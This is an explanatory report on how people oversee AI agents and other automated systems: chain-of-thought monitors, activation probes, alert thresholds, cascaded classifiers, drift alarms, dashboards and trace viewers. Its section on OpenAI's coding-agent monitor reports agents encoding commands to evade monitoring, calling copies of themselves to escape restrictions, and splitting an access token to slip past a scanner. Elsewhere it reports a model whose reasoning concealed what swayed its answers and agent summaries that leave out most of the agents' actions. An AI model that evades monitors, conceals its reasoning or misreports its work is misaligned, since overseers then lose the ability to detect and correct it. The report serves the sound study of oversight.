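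These tests probably overstate the problem. Work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, published in July 2026 and described by Exame, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. But an officer who wants to know whether the applicant's email influenced the agent still needs the text to mention the email.

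### Does reading the reasoning help?

A monitor may judge badly even when it has the relevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The task was unusually easy because the jury saw the correct answer along with the code, the reasoning and the model's answer. For one DeepSeek model, the jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models it graded, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

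In one case the DeepSeek model argued that an embedded null character, which marks the end of text, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury accepted the argument, but two human reviewers rejected it. The copying functions stop at the same null character, so the memory is sufficient. The study shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the evidence, but with at most 59 test cases per model, it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

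A more direct approach is to measure how well monitors perform with and without the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this with a score that combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. In these tests, monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs.

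In one simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a monitoring model missed more violations when it could read the chain of thought, as Exame reports. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or explain the drop in detection. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, and AISI also pointed out that models from the same family may share blind spots.

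An overseer can use both monitors. If the bank had run both and followed up a flag from either, it would have missed at most 19% of those violations, but it would have had more false alarms and paid for the computing to run a second monitor.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade whether a person could follow models' written reasoning and whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high. The paper describes this as a measure of how models behave by default, which cannot replace tests with models that try to evade oversight.

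On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning texts, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer ones.

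In some tests, Astra's reasoning did not reveal what had influenced its answers. When a health question included a patient's opinion, for example, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors with access only to actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them where they were easier to find. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

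Short reasoning matters more for oversight when it doesn't limit what the model can do. OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models without any chain of thought, and cites AISI's evaluations as suggesting that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. On those tasks, a monitor can see only the model's actions.

Astra's control over its own reasoning text also reversed a recent finding. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of such control as a safety advantage. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared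 with 16.1% for Sol. The March figure is not directly comparable, because longer texts are harder to control. When a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

A model's control over its reasoning is only a rough guide to its monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) finds that, across 12 models, the relationship between the two depends on the type of instruction and the evaluation. A model could use this control to evade a monitor. Astra sometimes evaded one when OpenAI told it to, but OpenAI found no evidence of steganography.

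The cause of the decline is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, although Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but architecture might still explain how much Astra can do without writing out any reasoning.

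In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated training data can increase control. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Google DeepMind has also said that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though the company still considers the model's reasoning legible.

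Further training may restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The result is encouraging, but it is still unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

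For now, deployers have little basis for comparing models. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators: outside access to the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning reveals that the model's actions don't. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, and their tests differ too much for direct comparison. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability, citing tests in which the model respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

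### Probes and other readings of internal states

A probe skips the written reasoning and works from the model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

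To train a probe, engineers collect examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. They run them through the model and save the activations from one of its layers. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's output is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each request.

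Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request beside several hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. Such a probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Using the highest score in the text avoids this problem but creates more chances for a false alarm as the text gets longer, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The team selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs.

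Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. These figures support Kramár and colleagues' description of "comparable performance" better than their stronger claim that the probes outperform language models. The weighting penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, which obscures how many attacks get through. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively.

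When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. All these figures come from test sets, not live traffic. The low running cost also excludes the work of installation. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes adding probes as a complex change that affects many parts of the infrastructure.

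A probe detects only what its training examples cover. To build one that fires when the agent dismisses a true sanctions match, the bank would need many labelled examples of such dismissals. It would also have to check that the probe provides information the text doesn't. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning included certain steps, such as tracing how data moves through a program. The probes did well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes also gained no extra advantage when the model processed its own reasoning instead of another model's. Such a probe may be detecting only what is already in the text.

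Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects by changing the model's activations. Li and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that their probe relied on with its average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with random parts. This suggests that the information affects the answer, although the result is on the edge of statistical significance. A second experiment examined why models defer to hints from an authority. Seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. There may not be one, or the methods may have missed it.

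Such experiments can help investigate a failure afterwards, but they are too slow and uncertain for an officer deciding on an application. Probes are fast enough, and they might catch some cases in which a hint changes the answer without any acknowledgment in the text. OpenAI is also studying activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

| Signal | Who can obtain it | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
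|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The provider, and deployers if the system outputs it | Almost nothing, but checking calibration takes known outcomes | Immediate; calibration only after outcomes arrive | May be badly wrong on the cases that matter or in a new setting |
| Population stability index | Anyone who holds the inputs | Low | Days or weeks, until there are enough cases | Measures change, not harm |
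| Saliency map | Anyone with the model's internals, or anyone who can rerun it on altered images | One extra computation per image, or many reruns | Seconds to minutes | Shows where the model is sensitive, not whether it is right |
| Chain of thought | The provider, deployers of open-weight models, and others if the provider shares it | High if a second model reads everything | Seconds, and before an action if the application waits | May omit the real reasons; newer models may write less of it |
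| Probe | The provider and deployers of open-weight models | Very low to run; labelled examples and engineering cost more | Immediate | Covers only what it was trained on and misses many disguised requests |
| Changing activations | The provider and deployers of open-weight models | High: repeated runs and specialist staff | After the event | Results are often inconclusive |

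## How warning systems turn signals into alerts

Suppose a probe gives one of the bank's applications a score of 0.7. An officer can act on that only if someone has already set a threshold, the score above which an application deserves attention. The system produces an alert only for scores above the threshold.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Every session the system checks ends up in one of four cells.

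| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful session | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless session | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. Both measures are part of signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, from response bias, the readiness to raise an alarm. An officer who fears blame for missing a sanctions match will flag more files, so she will catch more real matches and stop more innocent clients without getting better at telling them apart.

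For software, the threshold sets the response bias. If the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has d′ = 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97. Moving the threshold leaves d′ where it is and trades misses for false alarms. Reducing both takes a better signal.

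### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

A monitor with those rates sounds excellent. Suppose a company's agents run one million sessions a month, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor then produces

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 hits
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%. A reviewer has to open 106 flagged sessions, on average, to find one harmful one. Precision is low because the base rate is low. There are 9,999 harmless sessions for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones.

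Raising the threshold helps, at a price. The table keeps d′ at 3.97 and changes only the cut-off.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts | Harmful sessions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,081 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 160 | 60 | 37% |

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far into the tail, so a company has to measure these rates on its own traffic. The tradeoff will still run in the same direction.

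### Adding a second check

Running a follow-up check on the flagged sessions works better than raising the threshold. Suppose the follow-up check has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the screening check's. It keeps 85.5 of the 95 hits and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, which leaves about 186 alerts with a precision of 46%. Misses rise from 5 to 14.5, but raising the threshold to get a similar number of alerts would have found only 60 harmful sessions.

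The two checks' errors are probably not independent. Only sessions that the first model flagged reach the follow-up check, and whatever led the first model to flag a harmless session may well lead the second to flag it too. The error rate that matters is the follow-up check's rate on those sessions, which is usually higher than its rate on ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives false-alarm and miss rates for a two-stage classifier. Claude Code is a coding agent that by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead. A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same input again and reasons step by step. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's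 staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

So the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the hits. A follow-up check with those rates would leave about 555 alerts from the million sessions above, with a precision of 15%, which is a third of the independent check's precision. The estimate is rough because, with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

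When two checks make the same errors, the harm depends on how a company combines them. If both must flag a session before anyone sees it, shared false alarms are the problem, because the second check doesn't filter them out. Shared misses do no extra harm in this setup, since a miss by either check already keeps the session from being seen. If a flag from either check is enough, shared misses are the problem. Two checks that miss 5% and 10% of harmful sessions together miss 0.5% if their misses are independent, but 5% if the second check also misses every session the first one misses.

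### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Passing only suspicious cases to a check that needs more computation is an old idea. Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images. Its first layer used little computation and quickly rejected most of the picture. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use the same approach against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce information it should withhold, in this case mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

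The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response without the prompt. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

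They first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates each response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmless without the prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

The next design was a cascade, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. Computing use fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient main classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade and everything else. The small model still used 77% of the computing because it had to process all the traffic.

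The biggest remaining saving therefore lay in the screening stage, and the team replaced the small model with a much cheaper probe. In a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only 0.05% of traffic ended above the refusal threshold, so the follow-up stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe can raise so many false alarms because escalating an exchange takes only a little computing, whereas refusing it would deny the user an answer. The whole system uses 3.5% as much computing as the team's version of the older design. 3.5% of a 23.7% overhead is 0.8%, which is consistent with the overhead of about 1% that Anthropic quotes.

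The probe also helps because its errors differ from the classifier's. On past jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with the main classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights in that comparison on the same data they used to report the result, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

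The fall in cost is well supported, but the other gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the older design refuses 0.073% of live traffic and the cascade without probes refuses 0.036%. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The refusal rate also does not measure precision, which is the share of refused requests that were harmful.

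### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its staff's coding-agent traffic. The monitor received the full context of each session: what the agent had read, every tool call, and the chain of thought. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom and local set-ups, so the gap is less reassuring than a random 0.1% would be.

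The monitor caught agents that encoded commands to evade monitoring, called other copies of themselves to escape restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. After receiving the question "What is the time" hundreds of times in a row, one agent began to reply with instructions to delete files. OpenAI found no sabotage, deliberate underperformance or scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goal).

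OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others they had not. This is an easy test to pass, because employees report only what they notice, and the comparison leaves out behaviour that both they and the monitor miss. The monitor and the agents may also share blind spots. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors, including older models, over each session.

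OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model, working as an agent, that got around a scanner that had blocked its use of an access token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step looked acceptable on its own, and the evasion was visible only in the full sequence. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that assesses the entire session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alerts the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

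To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and failed only because the command timed out. The severity of that attempt depends on what else was running. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt people less.

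In August 2026, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring beyond coding agents and long sessions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the expanded system combines activation classifiers with automated investigators that work in several stages, making it more like Anthropic's design.

### Alarms for gradual change

To catch a slow decline, such as head-CT software that has become slightly worse since spring, engineers use rules that accumulate small deviations. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

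S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is today's deviation from normal, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and S starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit h. Good days lower S, but never below zero, so a long good spell cannot hide a later decline.

Suppose a hospital tracks how often radiologists disagree with the software, measured in standard deviations above the usual daily rate, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

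| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no single day was more than 1.6 standard deviations above normal. A rule that required one day above 2 standard deviations would not have triggered an alarm.

Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The next table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed daily values. The last column applies when the disagreement rate has risen by one standard deviation.

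| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 days | 6.4 days |
| 4 | 338 days | 8.3 days |
| 5 | 938 days | 10.3 days |

Each extra unit of h nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only two days of delay. That is a good tradeoff for one chart, but hospitals seldom run only one. If the safety officer runs 100 charts for different scanners, age groups and sites, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every three and a half days. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because the disagreement rate may rise when a new radiologist joins the department.

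### The sepsis model

Hospitals have years of experience with imprecise alerts. Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research which found that, at standard thresholds, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, with a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for each real one.

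In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

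| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | Sepsis rate | False alarm rate | Precision per visit | Precision per score, 4 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 2% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. At the same 60% hit rate, the old version's precision per visit was between 7% and 14%. Still, most of the new version's alerts were false, and a threshold copied from one hospital to another would have produced quite different results. Although MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half Michigan's, its precision was higher because its false alarm rate was much lower.

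The last two columns differ because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. A per-visit count treats an alert as right if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, while a per-score count requires sepsis within four hours. By the per-score count, staff would have to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one such case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same kind of gap in other data, with a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay and about 4% per score. If a ward gets an alert for every high score, a seller who quotes the per-visit figure overstates how often those alerts will be right.

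The 60% figure does not cover all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the scores are unreliable then. In Michigan that removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught at most 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%). Alerts may also inflate the model's measured accuracy, because the study counts a patient as septic partly on the basis of orders for cultures and antibiotics, and doctors may place those orders in response to an alert. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

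### What too many alerts do to people

If one eight-hour shift a day had to handle the month's 10,094 alerts from the million-session example, an alert would arrive every 86 seconds on average. Under guidance for control rooms in refineries and chemical plants, one operator can manage an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Those limits are for alarms that mostly need a quick, practised response, and judging whether an agent treated a bank client unfairly takes longer.

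People who receive more alerts than they can assess start to dismiss them. Doctors override from about half to more than nine-tenths of the drug-safety warnings in hospital prescribing software, depending on the study. Srikumar and Nguyen write that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout. Alerts are surely not the only reason for the burnout. A high override rate does not prove carelessness, because a careful doctor will also override nine in ten warnings if nine in ten do not apply to the patient.

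It is also hard to tell from acceptance rates whether users of coding agents read the approval prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so attentive users would have accepted most of them too. But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39%, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

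To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command the tester approved, and in 6 the tester refused a command the classifier allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

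Anthropic sells the product and was making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in this result. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people probably take more care with their own files, but they would have to take far more care to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The study supports replacing routine prompts with a classifier, but it does not show that the classifier outperforms someone who reviews each command properly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

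### Do fewer alerts mean more misses?

For a detector on its own, usually yes. The two-stage example missed 14.5 harmful sessions where the screening check alone missed 5, and auto mode's reasoning stage raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. But an alert prevents harm only if someone responds to it correctly:

share of harmful sessions stopped = share that raise an alert × share of those alerts that people act on

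The first factor is 95% with the screening check alone and 85.5%, or nine-tenths as much, with the follow-up check. Reviewers therefore stop more harmful sessions with the shorter queue if the longer one makes them less than nine-tenths as likely to act on a real alert. Suppose they act correctly on 90% of the real problems among 186 alerts and on 50% of those among 10,094. They then stop 77 harmful sessions with the shorter queue and 47 with the longer one. Those two percentages are invented, but the testers' record after 50 prompts makes a drop of that size plausible.

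Grouping cuts the number of interruptions without discarding anything. The sepsis model's many high scores for one patient can become a single entry on a watchlist. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would then assess between 4 and 8 alerts for each sepsis case, if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. But the entry is less urgent, because it no longer implies that sepsis is likely within hours. They also simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The number of alerts fell substantially but precision stayed low, as one would expect from a rule that removes repeats whether they are right or wrong. A ward that adopts this rule should still send an alert during the eight hours if the patient's score rises sharply.

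For agents, grouping can also improve detection, as in OpenAI's split-token case, where the evidence was in the sequence of actions. Auto mode uses a simple form of grouping. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The system calls on the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single false alarm leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user.

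Prioritising means ranking alerts by likely harm and working from the top, as OpenAI does when it sends severe cases to people first. The evidence for this is weaker, because although OpenAI's replay found only low-severity misses, the set was small and the company graded the severity itself. Ranking also depends on accurate scores, since a serious case with a low score will sit at the bottom of the queue and may never be reviewed.

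A company can find some of the harmful sessions it misses by reviewing a sample of the alerts it drops. In the million-session example, the follow-up check clears about 9,900 flagged sessions, of which 9 or 10 are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of these has about a 62% chance of including at least one harmful session. A sample of the same size from the sessions that the screening check never flagged has about a 0.5% chance, because only 5 of those roughly 990,000 sessions are harmful.

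## What dashboards and trace viewers show, and what people make of them

An overseer who receives an alert usually opens either a dashboard, which summarises many cases in a few numbers and charts, or a trace viewer, which shows a single task step by step. Both leave out most of the record because nobody has time to read all of it.

### Four choices behind every number

A dashboard's builder has to decide what to measure, over what period, for which groups of cases, and what to compare the result with. Suppose a hospital's dashboard compares the accuracy of its head-CT software over the past month with the previous month's, for all scanners together. The software reads 1,000 scans a month, 50 of them from a new scanner, and an update has made it much worse on the new scanner's images. Because those images are only 5% of the total, the drop may be hard to see in the combined figure.

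| | Scans per month | Accuracy last month | Accuracy this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 950 | 96% | 96% |
| New scanner | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| All scanners | 1,000 | 95.7% | 94.2% |

The software now misreads 20 of the new scanner's 50 scans instead of 5, but the dashboard shows overall accuracy falling by only 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 scans a month, accuracy typically differs by about one point between months by chance, so the safety officer has little reason to investigate. If the dashboard gave the new scanner its own line, the 30-point fall would stand out, because chance differences between groups of 50 scans are typically about six to eight points.

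The overall figure could also have fallen for another reason. If the software still read 90% of the new scanner's images correctly, but the hospital had moved 30% of its scans to that machine, overall accuracy would be

0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 90% = 94.2%

In that case the update did no harm, and reversing it would not help.

Finer groups also produce more false alarms. Suppose the hospital splits the 1,000 scans into 40 groups of 25 by scanner, age and site, and the software's true accuracy is 96% in every group. About three groups will still show 88% or less by chance, and someone will have to look into them.

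Averaging over a long period understates recent problems. If the new scanner's accuracy had dropped to 60% only in the last three days of the month, its monthly figure would be 87%. But a short period contains too few cases to give a reliable figure. The new scanner produces fewer than two scans a day, so its daily accuracy would usually be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Comparing each month with the previous one can hide a lasting fault. If nobody fixes the software, next month's dashboard will compare 94.2% with 94.2% and show no change. A fixed reference, such as the accuracy the hospital measured when it installed the software, keeps the loss visible. With a pass mark of 90% for the whole hospital, the dashboard would show green throughout.

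Accuracy is a questionable measure because it gives a missed bleed the same weight as a false alarm. In a hospital where 14.4% of scans contain a bleed, software that never flagged anything would be 85.6% accurate. Measuring accuracy also requires confirmed diagnoses, which take time, so a hospital may instead count disagreements between the software and its radiologists. That count falls, and so looks better, when radiologists start to accept the software's mistakes.

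### A dashboard for coding agents

GitLab, whose platform stores and manages software projects, had an AI Governance Dashboard in beta in October 2026. It covers the company's own agents and outside ones such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Three tiles at the top count the agents that ran, the sessions they started and the tool calls they made over the past seven or 30 days. Each tile also shows a daily trend and the change from the previous period. Further down, a manager can compare the agents in use with the approved ones, find the projects with the most agent activity and see which developers to contact.

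These counts work well as an inventory. A manager can see that a team started using a new agent last week and ask the team about it. The counts don't show whether the agent's code worked or whether anyone had authorised what it did. They also don't show whether a tool call caused damage, because reading a file and deleting a folder each add one to the total.

Damaging calls are also too rare to change that total much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 355,942 actions by coding agents and found that 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, 10,000 tool calls would include about 30 such commands, and doubling them would raise the total on the tile by only 0.3%.

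A tile that counted risky actions would be more useful but harder to define. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions by risk.

A manager has to open a session to judge the work itself. For GitLab's own agents, the session page shows the developer's prompt, the tools called, the model and the project changed, and the manager can download an unalterable copy. GitLab presents the dashboard as a remedy for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge. But someone has to run a command to set up the connections that send data from outside agents. An agent on a machine without that connection would presumably be missing from the counts, so a low number can mean few agents or few connected machines.

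### What a trace viewer adds

A trace viewer usually shows the steps of one task as a list or a tree. The reader can expand a step to see its inputs and outputs, and viewers for agents that use websites often add screenshots. Designers hide most of the detail at first because most of it is unimportant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces of agents doing web tasks. On average a trace had 12 steps, and only about three contained information a reader needed to check the answer, such as a filter the agent had set or a price it had read. The rest were steps such as page loads, scrolling and failed attempts. Labelling these fairly short traces took the researchers about 20 hours.

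Few overseers have time for full reviews. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that the developers relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full reviews.

Even a full review covers only what the agent did, so an officer has to know which steps should be in the trace to notice that one is missing.

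### Summaries written by the agent

Coding agents normally finish with a message about what they did, and many developers read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such messages with the logs of real coding sessions, drawn from a public collection of 5,851. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. They measured how much a summary left out as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

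The average was 0.906, so the summaries mentioned about 9% of the actions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each summary without the log and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored each list from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the log, and the average was 0.20. They interpret this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but the low average mostly reflects how short the summaries are. The score penalises short lists so heavily that a list of four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

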